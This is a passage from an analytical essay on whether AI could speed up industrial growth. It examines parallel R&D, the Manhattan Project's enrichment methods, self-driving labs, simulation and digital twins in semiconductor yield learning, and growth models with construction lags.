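where c is about 1.54 for 10 teams and 2.51 for 100. With an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6, the fastest of 10 teams takes about 15 months and the fastest of 100 about 9. The first nine extra teams save nine months, and the next ninety save only six more.

The assumptions of independence and a normal distribution both make the estimate too optimistic. Rival teams often buy from the same suppliers and run into the same scientific problems, so their delays are not independent. The normal distribution also has no minimum, so with 100,000 teams the formula gives a time below zero.

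The table compares three cases with the same average and standard deviation. In the middle column, half of the variance comes from obstacles that all the teams share. In the last column, every project takes 18 months plus a random delay that averages 6 months. The delay follows an exponential distribution, so it is usually short but occasionally long.

| Number of teams | Independent, no minimum | Half the variance shared | 18-month minimum |
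|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| 100 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 18 |

If there is an 18-month minimum, ten teams get almost all of the possible gain. As with the two cost curves in the previous section, we can't tell from a few ordinary projects which column is right, so the calculation doesn't settle whether a hard floor exists.

Chipmakers already race each other in this way. TSMC, Intel and Samsung each developed a 2-nanometre-generation process, and all three began production within months of one another in 2025. They buy many of the same machines and aim for similar launch dates, so their timing is some evidence of shared limits. Because these companies already compete, today's development times include part of the gain from having rivals.

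### Nelson's aircraft example

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for parallel development in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) restates his example of an air force that wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design is best. A prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it needs another 50 months and $100 million.

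With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months, and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36 per cent, so the expected time drops to 50.8 months. The expected cost also drops, to $88 million, because the second prototype costs less than it saves by making the expensive outcome less likely. Adding more prototypes shortens the expected time further but raises the expected cost. By the same arithmetic, five prototypes take 42.3 months and cost $104 million, and ten take 40.2 months and cost $150 million.

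In Nelson's model, no number of prototypes can bring the time below 40 months, because even a good design must go through two stages in sequence, 20 months of testing and then 20 of development. Extra prototypes only make the builder more likely to reach that minimum.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, would cost only $80.4 million but take 65.7 months. The sequential approach is more attractive when a failed project shows how to improve the next one. Failures usually do this in yield learning, so a builder who runs every trial at once loses some of those lessons and has to run more trials to compensate.

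In a memo for RAND, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel paths most clearly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. A radically new chip technology meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because a pilot line for advanced chips can cost billions of dollars. An actor that didn't care about cost could ignore that expense if it could get the machines.

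### What the Manhattan Project gained

The United States followed this strategy in the Second World War. According to Scherer, officials initially backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, expecting in May 1942 that each would cost about $100 million. They carried four into production.

Bomb-makers had to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the work was divided in early 1942. Columbia University studied gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, and centrifuges, which spin it. Berkeley worked on electromagnetic separation, which bends beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. Meanwhile, a group in Chicago designed reactors to make plutonium, an alternative to enriched uranium.

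In December 1941, centrifuges were one of the two favoured methods of enriching uranium. But the machines broke down after short runs, and the Army dropped the method in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. If the Army had backed only centrifuges, it would probably have had no uranium bomb in 1945. The idea was sound, since centrifuges later became a standard way to enrich uranium, but the engineers could not make them reliable in time.

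The remaining methods ended up being used together. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, says that both the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, and the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, remained in doubt well into 1944. The Army therefore added a third plant, S-50, which used heat to separate the uranium. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* explains that S-50's output became K-25's input. It took all three plants to produce enough enriched uranium for the war's only uranium bomb.

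The fastest-of-many calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the builder discards every method but one, whereas in this case partial successes added up. It also leaves out the competition between projects for resources such as engineers, materials and managers' attention.

Even with almost unlimited money and several methods, the Manhattan Project took about two and a half years to get from the start of construction at Y-12 in February 1943 to the use of the uranium bomb in August 1945. The plutonium design, which relied on separate reactors and factories, was first tested three weeks before that. Independent projects whose finish dates could vary by several months would seldom finish so close together. The two efforts shared a bomb laboratory and a leadership that wanted both bombs as soon as possible, so the timing is consistent with shared obstacles, although a single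 coincidence is weak evidence. The project supports parallel development mainly as insurance against choosing the wrong method.

### Self-driving laboratories

The best recent evidence on running large numbers of experiments comes from self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how the software uses its current model to select experiments and turns them into instructions for the machines. It then analyses the results, updates the model and selects again.

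*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared such software with another way of choosing experiments. In the median study, the other method needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result, and the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100 across studies. Most of the comparisons were with random choice, which no competent engineer would use. In a simple test with one variable, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder test with ten variables, 50 expert chemists did better than the software for the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software had overtaken them on average.

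These figures count experiments, not calendar time. Much of the software saves experiments by waiting for each result before choosing the next trial, so fewer trials run at once and more run one after another. That is sensible when each trial is expensive and quick, but it could be a serious mistake for a chip process. Sixty wafers with randomly chosen settings take about three months if they go through the line together, whereas ten well-chosen wafers take two and a half years if each has to wait for the previous one's result. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the advantage of clever selection peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because the order matters less once a laboratory has covered enough of the possibilities. A builder with plenty of money could therefore make up for much of the missing feedback by running many more experiments at once.

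In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used a laboratory run by OpenAI's GPT-5 model and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to look for a cheaper mixture for making proteins with extracts from bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed thousands of mixtures at a time, robots prepared and tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

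The work took six months, although each mixture needed only about 20 hours to react. Six rounds of 20 hours take five days, about 3 per cent of the total. Much of the remaining time presumably went on preparing ingredients, waiting for robots and improving the procedure. More equipment and better planning can shorten such delays, so the experiment doesn't suggest that the laboratory was near a physical limit.

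It also shows why a long list of trials may not remove the need for further rounds. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 ingredients that were not on the original list. Staff bought those they could find, and several ended up in the best mixtures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model set a new record within three rounds and two months of getting a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. Staff also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA between rounds, and these improvements arrived at the same stage as the record, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI.

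This method is harder to use in chip production. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) notes that researchers have to simplify many real experiments to fit the usual software, and proposes a method for processes with several stages. Mistakes also do more harm than in a purely digital task, since a wrong command can damage a machine or waste scarce material.

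### How many rounds a search needs

Mathematicians have studied how much a search loses when its results arrive in a few large batches instead of one at a time. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, analyse the search for the highest point of an unknown function from noisy measurements. The function could be a plant's yield, which depends on the process settings. Their method tests the settings it is least certain about, discards those that the results rule out, and then runs a larger batch on the rest. For a total of T trials, the number of batches is at most

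B = ⌈log₂(log₂ T)⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is five batches for a thousand trials, six for a million and seven for a trillion. For a million trials, the first batch has 1,000 and the second about 32,000. The method's losses, added up over all the trials, still grow at nearly the lowest rate possible for a search that sees every result before choosing the next trial.

Later work suggests this number is hard to improve on. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) shows that choosing the batch sizes as results come in gives essentially no advantage in the worst case. For a related problem, *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) proves that a number of batches proportional to log log T is necessary and sufficient to keep the extra losses small.

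A builder in a hurry might need fewer batches of trials. These results count each poor trial as a loss, as a company selling the output would. A builder who cares only about the final recipe can run far more trials in the first batch and accept that most will fail.

If their assumptions hold, the proofs support the optimists, because they show that a huge number of possible settings does not in itself require many rounds of trials. They assume that engineers already know which settings to vary and that small changes have small effects. The first assumption fails when a fault is unforeseen, and the second comes close to failing for a chip that does not work at all unless many things are right at once. The number of trials can also grow very steeply with the number of settings, and a modern process has thousands.

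A useful forecast would therefore need to estimate depth for a particular technology. Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimate how long the AI workers would need. A good way to estimate that time would be to count the experiments that must be done one after another.

### Copies of a pilot line

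Extra pilot lines help most with rare faults. The worn valve in the earlier example would probably show up only after about 3,000 wafers. One pilot line that finishes 1,000 wafers a month would take three months to make that many, while ten lines would take nine days once their first wafers came out. Engineers could also run risky experiments on one line without disturbing the others.

The scarcity of tools, which sceptics raise as an objection to parallel lines, limits a hundred lines much more than it limits ten. If each line had two EUV lithography machines, ten lines would need 20, nearly half of what ASML sold in 2024, and a hundred lines would need 200. Pilot lines could share machines, however. If an EUV machine prints 150 wafers an hour, works 70 per cent of the time and has to print 20 layers on each wafer, it can handle about 3,800 wafers a month, enough for three pilot lines of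 1,000 wafers each. An actor that didn't mind the cost could also take machines from ordinary production. ASML sold about 250 of them from 2018 to 2024, so borrowing 20 would reduce the world's output of advanced chips without stopping it.

Measurement could become the next bottleneck. If it takes four hours to cut open a chip and examine it under an electron microscope, one sample from each of 1,024 wafers would keep a single microscope busy for 171 days. Twenty microscopes would finish in nine days, and electron microscopes are much easier to buy than EUV machines. Engineers also don't need an exact result from every wafer. In a test of all 1,024 combinations, each setting has one value on 512 wafers and another on the rest. Even if yield varies by 10 percentage points from wafer to wafer, the difference in average yield between the two groups has a standard error of only about 0.6 points.

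Averaging over more trials doesn't remove errors that affect many of them in the same way, so someone has to find and correct those errors. In the first round at Ginkgo's laboratory, Smith and colleagues found that supposedly identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40 per cent. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately and replaced others that formed solid particles. Typical variation then fell to 17 per cent.

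Pilot lines also differ from one another. Suppose their yields vary by 3 percentage points for unknown reasons, and a new recipe adds 2 points. If engineers test the new recipe on one line and the old recipe on another, the difference between the lines could easily hide the improvement. Engineers usually address this by running both recipes on every line and comparing them within each line. This uses some of the extra capacity, but a recipe that works on ten slightly different lines is more likely to work in the full-scale plant.

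Faults that appear only at full volume are harder to deal with. If residue builds up in a chamber and starts to flake off after 3,000 wafers, the fault won't appear on any of ten lines that process 300 wafers each, although together they process 3,000. Life tests that run many units for a short time can miss failures from wear for the same reason. Engineers can age one chamber quickly by running blank wafers through it continuously. At 20 an hour, 3,000 wafers take about six days. But blank wafers may not leave the same residue as real ones, and the engineers have to know which chamber to test.

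Small trials can also give the wrong ranking. In standard 96-well plates, one of Smith and colleagues' best mixtures produced three times as much protein as another, but in larger tubes it produced about 10 per cent less, probably because the mixtures get different amounts of oxygen. A chipmaker could avoid this by experimenting on full-size production lines from the start, and a builder with enough money could equip several before it knew which process would work. But it could learn some things only by running those lines, so building them and completing at least one round of full-scale production would stay on the critical path.

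## Simulation and digital twins in place of physical trials

Engineers could skip some rounds of production altogether if they could try changes on a computer first. The total time T for yield learning would then be

T = N × L + C

where N is the number of physical rounds that remain, L is the length of each, and C is the computing time that delays the next round. Eight rounds of 90 days take 720 days. If simulation makes six of them unnecessary, the remaining two take 180 days, plus C.

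Simulations can take substantial computing time. *EPreNet* reports that one detailed simulation of plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas removes material from the wafer, takes several hours to days. A thousand day-long runs would take one computer nearly three years, but 100 computers could finish them in ten days if no run depended on another. Researchers also train fast approximations, called surrogate models, on the results of slow simulations. *Enhancing plasma etching efficiency via physics-based modeling and machine learning* (2026) uses this method because its physics model is too slow for engineers to search through many settings.

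N has to include any rounds that engineers run only to collect data for the model. If they need one such round, three rounds remain instead of two, and the total rises to 270 days.

### Four levels of model

No single model covers everything from atoms to a whole factory, so engineers use different ones for different questions.

| Level | What goes in | What the model computes | How engineers check it | Trials it could replace |
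|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms and materials | Types and positions of atoms, energy of incoming particles | Forces and reactions between atoms | Laboratory measurements on simple surfaces | Early tests of new materials and gases |
| One process step | Starting shape and machine settings | The shape or film that the step leaves | Microscope images of wafers cut open | Short runs to tune a recipe |
| Full process sequence | All the recipes, and how much each one varies | The finished structure and the share with faults | Measurements along the line and electrical tests | Full-length runs to see how steps interact |
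| Factory flow | Machines, routes, processing times, breakdowns | Queues, cycle time and output | The plant's own records | Trials of new schedules or extra machines |

*From Atoms to Reactors* (Filipovic, 2025) describes how the first two levels connect. Quantum-mechanical calculations give the forces between atoms, and a second program uses such forces to move the atoms in tiny steps. One simulation of this kind found the energy that ions of a common etching gas need to knock material off silicon dioxide. Engineers would otherwise have to estimate this energy from etched wafers.

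The largest simulation Filipovic mentions handles more than 600,000 atoms, which would fill a cube of silicon about 23 nanometres wide. Time is a bigger obstacle than size. These programs typically advance by about a femtosecond per step, so one second of etching would take 10¹⁵ steps. The steps must run in sequence, so they can't be divided among more computers. Atomic models therefore mostly supply values for coarser ones. In one example from *Digital Twins for Plasma-Surface Interactions in Atomic Layer Etching*, researchers checked an atomic simulation of silicon etching against experiments, then used it to set the parameters of a simpler model.

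A model of one process step first uses the machine's power, pressure and gas flow to calculate the streams of particles that reach the wafer. It then calculates how those particles change the surface. ViennaPS, an open-source program developed by Filipovic's institute at TU Wien in Vienna, does the second calculation. In one case, researchers adjusted a model to match structures 100 nanometres wide, and it then correctly predicted how the same process would etch structures 50 nanometres wide.

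Filipovic writes that simulation could shorten development cycles from months to days. That may be true for a single recipe, but engineers already tune single recipes in short partial runs, so much of the time saved would come from those runs rather than from the 90-day rounds.

To directly replace the 90-day rounds, a simulation would have to model the full sequence, passing the result of each step, including any error, on to the next. Even two steps can be hard to model together. In *AI-Assisted Composite Etch Model for MPT*, Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a method that prints and etches a layer twice to get finer patterns. They found the interaction between the two passes so hard to model that they trained an AI system to predict the final pattern directly.

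The most impressive figure for a full manufacturing sequence is a claim by Lam Research, a vendor that makes etching machines and sells simulation software. Lam modelled the whole process for an advanced type of transistor and used machine learning to choose new targets for the transistor's measurements. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins*, the share of simulated structures that passed rose from 1.6 to 87.2 per cent. Lam calibrated the model with data from real wafers, but both percentages come from the simulation, and the article reports no wafers made to the new targets. The model also checked only for faults that engineers had defined in advance.

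Factory-flow models are easier to trust because engineers know the rules and can time every machine. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) uses a standard test case with 1,314 machines and products that need between 242 and 583 steps. Factory-flow models can reduce L by showing where wafers queue and which extra machines would shorten the wait, but they can't reduce N because they don't predict yield.

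### What counts as a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular process, machine or plant that engineers keep updated with measurements from it. *Digital Twins for Plasma-Surface Interactions in Atomic Layer Etching* adds that information must flow both ways, so that the model changes as the machine does and can also guide the machine. Many products sold as digital twins are ordinary simulations by that standard.

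Chipmakers still seem far from having a digital twin of a whole fab. *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026), a review of research on joining and stacking finished chips, concludes that the use of digital twins in that field is still at an early stage. Engineers still design chip processes by slow, costly trial and error, according to *Optimizing Plasma-Assisted Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing*, a presentation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Jambunathan, Nonaka and colleagues, 2026).

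### Calibration, and why models fail

An engineer can set a machine's power and gas flow, but the result depends on how many particles of each kind reach the wafer. The controls don't show these numbers, which vary between machines and recipes. Calibration means adjusting such numbers in the model until its results match measurements.

*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much calibration can improve a simulator's predictions. The process studied cuts deep trenches in silicon by alternately etching it and coating the trench walls to protect them. Chipmakers use it for the vertical connections in stacked chips, among other things. The researchers adjusted eight parameters in the simulator ViennaPS to match microscope images of some trenches, then used it to predict others. Without calibration, the predicted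 depths were wrong by more than 80 per cent on average. With it, the error was 2.5 per cent for one recipe and 0.8 per cent for another.

About ten measured trenches were enough to calibrate the model. For the first recipe, the average error in depth fell from 4.3 micrometres with six trenches to 0.6 with ten, and hardly improved after that. But each recipe needed its own calibration, and the test trenches differed from the others only in width and in the number of etching cycles. The experiment shows that a calibrated model can predict new cases of a familiar recipe, which is much easier than predicting the result of a new recipe.

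Their measurements also show that a simple model can become inaccurate when extrapolated too far. After 10 cycles, the trenches made with the first recipe were about 7 to 8 micrometres deep. A model that assumed the same progress in every cycle would predict 49 to 55 micrometres after 70 cycles, but the trenches were only 39 to 47 micrometres deep. Etching slows as a trench gets deeper because it is harder for particles to reach the bottom. ViennaPS calculates how particles travel into the trench, so it can account for this slowdown.

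A physics model fails in the same way if it leaves out an effect that matters only under new conditions. Filipovic warns that models fitted to experiments may not work for new gases or machine settings. The number of trials needed for calibration also depends on how well engineers understand the process. For a simple type of film deposition with one dominant reaction, *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) finds that two experiments are enough to predict the required time to within 5 per cent. *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026) used results from 34 real experiments on a harder process, the etching of deep, narrow holes. Models based on the data alone still predicted poorly, but the predictions improved when the researchers added what engineers already knew about the process.

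Searching a model for the best recipe makes the model's errors more harmful, because the search can pick settings that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of chips that process light, therefore tested its models on designs that an optimiser had altered as well as on ordinary ones. Some types of neural network became less reliable on the altered designs. Models that included the physics of the process held up better, as did one common type of network. Engineers can limit the damage by penalising settings far from their data, but then the search is less likely to find anything new.

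### Engineers against algorithms

The best-known comparison of human and computer process development took place in a simulation. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, who all worked at Lam, set up a game in which players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide.

Each player chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and received six measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes, based on real costs. The player with the lowest total cost won. A random recipe had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of meeting all the targets.

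Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best senior engineer met the targets for $105,000. The researchers then ran three algorithms 100 times each. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from earlier results to choose the next trial. They started with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one attempt continue past that engineer's total, and it cost $739,000.

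The algorithms did much better when the best engineer made the early choices and narrowed the range of settings. The best combination reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, about half what the engineer needed alone. The cost was higher if the engineer handed over too early, because the algorithms had too little to work with, or too late, because the algorithms were better at the final adjustments.

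Combining the engineer with the algorithm halved the cost but would save much less time. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, so a typical batch cost $5,000, and $105,000 would pay for 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each. If half of the combination's $52,000 went on the engineer's batches, it would need about 5 batches from the engineer and 13 from the algorithm. Those 18 batches would run in sequence, only three fewer than the engineer would need alone. As in self-driving laboratories, larger batches would waste more recipes but save time.

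The algorithms in the game had no built-in knowledge of etching, but newer AI systems do. Jia and colleagues compared several ways of searching for the eight numbers in their model. They measured error with a combined score, where 1 corresponds to errors of 10 per cent in depth and 2 degrees in the angle of the walls. After ten rounds of simulation, random search had reached 1.86. Adding suggestions from a language model lowered the score to 0.77, and adding a statistical model as well lowered it to 0.40. The language model helped most at the start and the statistical model later, so the language model's role was much like that of the engineer in Kanarik's game.

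These tests reduced the number of simulation runs, not the number of wafers used. *VPEvolve* (2026) addresses a task closer to an engineer's daily work. It gives a language model process manuals and tools to examine the chip's layout, and lets it edit recipes for correcting the patterns that a lithography machine prints. The system gets ten evaluations by commercial software for each case. These evaluations don't establish whether a recipe that works in the software also works on a wafer.

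*Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a conference talk on Kanarik's study, describes the simulated process as useful even though it was "not precisely predictive". The simulation was accurate enough to compare ways of searching for a recipe, but not to take the winning recipe straight to production.

### Estimating measurements from sensor data

Fabs physically measure only a sample of their wafers because measuring takes time and money. Virtual metrology fills the gaps by estimating results such as film thickness from the machine's sensor readings. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists the main difficulties: few wafers have real measurements to train the model on, machines drift over time, and a model for one machine may not work on another. Engineers often train a separate model for each chamber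 or product, and *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) notes that this can limit the model's use elsewhere.

The time saved can be large when the physical measurement destroys the sample. *Pattern‐Aware Intelligence Enables Nondestructive, Rapid Quantification of High‐Aspect‐Ratio Silicon Etching* estimates the depth and shape of etched structures from images of the surface. It reports an average accuracy of about 94 per cent and cuts the time from hours to less than a minute. At a minute each, 1,024 samples would take about 17 hours, compared with 171 days on one electron microscope.

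An error of 6 per cent is acceptable for finding the few wafers that are very different from the rest, but too large for the final adjustments to an advanced chip. Virtual metrology mainly shortens the analysis after a round, not the time wafers take to move through the line. It may save a round if it reveals a drifting machine before the machine spoils a whole batch.

### What made simulation work for cars and aircraft

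Aircraft makers have already replaced many physical tests with simulation. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Carmakers also simulate crashes of a new model many times before they crash a prototype.

Both industries had advantages that chipmakers lack. The equations for airflow date from the nineteenth century, and engineers can measure how a car's steel bends and tears by testing small pieces. They can film a crash and put sensors all over the car, so they know where the model went wrong. New designs also resemble old ones, which gives engineers decades of tests to compare with. In chipmaking, many reaction rates are unknown, and later layers bury much of the chip's structure. A speck of dust too small to see can also ruin a chip.

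Even so, physical tests remain. In 2009 a load test on the 787 showed more strain where the wings join the body than Boeing's computer model had predicted. Boeing had to strengthen the joint, which delayed the first flight by about six months. The aircraft reached its first customer more than three years late, largely because of problems with suppliers and assembly. Testing fewer wings did not make the project fast, because other work was on the critical path.

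### Whether a model has to predict yield

Sceptics argue that nobody can simulate yield, because hundreds of steps interact and engineers can't model a fault they don't know exists.

Predicting the yield of a new chip process without running wafers is hard because a simulation can make errors at every step. Suppose a chip needs 500 steps and the model has a 99 per cent chance of being right about each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all 500 is less than 1 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 61 per cent.

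The reply is that a model only has to help engineers choose the next trial well, and doesn't have to predict yield. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*. They want engineers to use models to decide which experiments to run, and to keep wafers mainly for checking the results. Some of them work at Nvidia and Intel, which have a commercial interest in the idea.

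A fairly poor model can be very useful for this purpose. Suppose engineers have 1,000 possible fixes for a fault, ten of which would work, and they can test 50 in each round. If they choose at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of including one that works. Now suppose a model picks the 200 fixes it rates most promising, including eight of the ten that would work. Although 192 of its choices would fail, testing 50 of the 200 gives a 90 per cent chance of success. The expected number of rounds falls from about two and a half to just over one.

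*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a real machine that cuts finished wafers into chips with a laser. No accurate simulator exists for this process, and experts usually need two to four weeks to adapt it to a new product. The software chose 11 settings at a time and used the results to choose again. It used quick optical checks first and saved the slow strength tests, which break the chips, for promising settings. On production wafers it found a process that was 34 per cent faster than the experts' version and left the chips just as strong. Some of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes the machine.

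That is good evidence that engineers can improve a process without being able to simulate it. But cutting is a single step at the end of production, and engineers see the results soon afterwards. When a fault takes three months to appear, each wrong choice wastes far more time.

The saving of six rounds out of eight depends on what causes the faults. If the cause is a worn valve and all 1,000 fixes are changes to the recipe, ranking them won't help. If four of the eight rounds deal with dust, wear or effects that nobody thought to model, simulation can remove at most four, and the remaining four take 360 days.

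The sceptics are therefore probably right that some full-length rounds will remain, but there could be fewer than today. The number depends heavily on whether the process is new. A company that copies a process it already runs can calibrate its models with years of data from the first plant, and most of the faults will be familiar. For a radically new technology, the first full-length run provides much of the data for the model and is also the model's first real test. If the goal is to make more chips quickly, an AI system might do better to copy an existing process than to invent a better one.

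## How delays at single plants limit the growth of a whole economy

If simulation and parallel testing don't eliminate every full-length round of production, a new fab will still take years to reach full output. But an economy can grow fast if it keeps starting enough plants, as the earlier example of a country with ten plants showed. Its growth rate depends on both how long each plant takes to build and how much it produces. The relation between the two is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one thing.

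### An economy with one kind of machine

Imagine an economy whose only product is a machine that makes more machines. It has K machines at work, and each makes a new machines a year. A new machine starts work L years after the economy commits the resources for it, so L is the construction lag. The machines that start work today come from resources that a smaller economy committed L years ago, so the stock grows by

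dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the economy grows at a steady rate g, its stock L years ago was today's stock multiplied by exp(−gL). Putting that into the first equation gives

g = a × exp(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a faster-growing economy was smaller when it committed the resources. Solving the equation by trial with a = 0.8 and a two-year lag gives g of about 0.38, because exp(−0.75) is 0.47 and 0.8 × 0.47 is about 0.38. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g, or about 1.8 years.

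| Construction lag | Doubling time, a = 0.8 | Doubling time, a = 1.6 | Doubling time, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 25 days |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 3 months |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 4 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |

A long lag therefore doesn't rule out fast growth. Even with a four-year lag and a = 0.8, output doubles every 2.6 years, far faster than in any large economy to date. To grow this fast, the economy must have about two machines under construction for every one at work. With a = 10, it must have about 14 under construction for every one at work.

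The lag reduces the benefit of greater efficiency. Without a lag, doubling a, the number of machines each machine makes a year, halves the doubling time. With a four-year lag, it cuts the doubling time by only about a quarter, from 2.6 years to 1.9, and halving the lag would help about as much. To double output every year with a four-year lag, each machine would have to make about 11 others a year. Doubling every six months would require about 355, and every three months about 180,000. The equation sets no minimum doubling time, but a builder who couldn't shorten a four-year lag would soon reach a practical minimum.

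The equation also describes an economy that is already growing steadily. A builder who starts from nothing gets no output for the first four years, whatever the value of a.

### Binder's model of full automation

Real economies need many kinds of capital, each with its own lag. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts behind the essay discussed earlier, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. For this estimate, Binder combines the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, with data on the buildings and equipment each industry uses.

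If x is a list of every industry's yearly output, and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is the materials and services that industries use up in production, Dx is the capital that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, which makes $100 of goods a year, uses $50 of them as materials and spends $10 on replacing old equipment. That leaves $40 to invest. If it takes $50 of capital to produce $100 of goods a year, the industry can grow at 40/50, or 0.8 a year. This growth rate is what *a* stood for in the economy with one machine.

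The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed this method in the 1930s, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the tables capture what industries need from one another, but it comes from an economy whose industries changed only gradually.

Binder automates the tables by replacing each industry's workers with robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost nonstop. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. Plants run around the clock except for maintenance.

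The results in the table below keep today's production methods. Each row adds a further cost to the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption, from a standard model of saving | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

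These figures are similar to the estimate of about a year in Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*. They also don't seem to be specific to the United States. On a coarser set of tables for rich countries, Binder gets 0.54 for the United States with free labour, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France.

Lags lower the growth rate by 0.11 in this calculation, and spending proceeds of automation on consumption lowers it by more than twice as much.

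### How long the lags are

The lags have a small effect partly because Binder assumes they are short, at six months for structures and one month for equipment. With lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment, and without the costs of mining and fuel, growth would be 0.46 per year instead of 0.79, and the economy would double in a year and a half.

For buildings that take a year or more, Binder counts half the construction time as the lag, because the builder spreads the spending over that time. If spending is steady over twelve months, the average dollar is spent six months before the building opens.

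The same reasoning gives a shorter lag for a fab. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a building over 24 months and then $15 billion on tools over the next 12. Output then rises steadily to its full level over another 12 months, which loses about as much production as a six-month delay. Counting that delay, the average lag between spending and output is 30 months for the building and 12 months for the tools. Weighted by cost, the overall average is 16.5 months, although the fab takes four years from groundbreaking to full output. With a = 0.8, a lag of 16.5 months gives a doubling time of 1.6 years, compared with 2.6 for a four-year lag. Sceptics who apply the full four years to a growth calculation therefore overstate how much the delay slows growth. The average excludes the months that suppliers spend making the tools, which count as a delay in the suppliers' own industries.

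In a later part of the series, Binder gives each industry its own lag, including the time a new plant takes to reach full operation, which matters most in heavy industry and chipmaking. Before any allowance for mining costs or consumption, these lags lower growth from 0.79 to 0.68 a year and raise the doubling time from about ten and a half months to about a year.

That result assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and that robot crews build as fast as the fastest projects on record. Binder also assumes that AI cuts the time to bring a finished plant into full operation to about a third. For advanced chips, he assumes the production cycle falls from 90 days to about 30. The wafer in the earlier example, which spends 28 days in processing, would then spend almost no time waiting for tools, so a real fab would need much spare equipment to achieve this.

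Binder's assumption about plant start-up is harder to justify. He lists the time fabs need to raise their yields among the physical limits that AI cannot eliminate, but assumes that AI could greatly shorten it. A threefold cut is possible if better diagnosis and simulation remove most rounds of yield learning, as in the example where three rounds replaced eight, but nobody has shown this for a new process.

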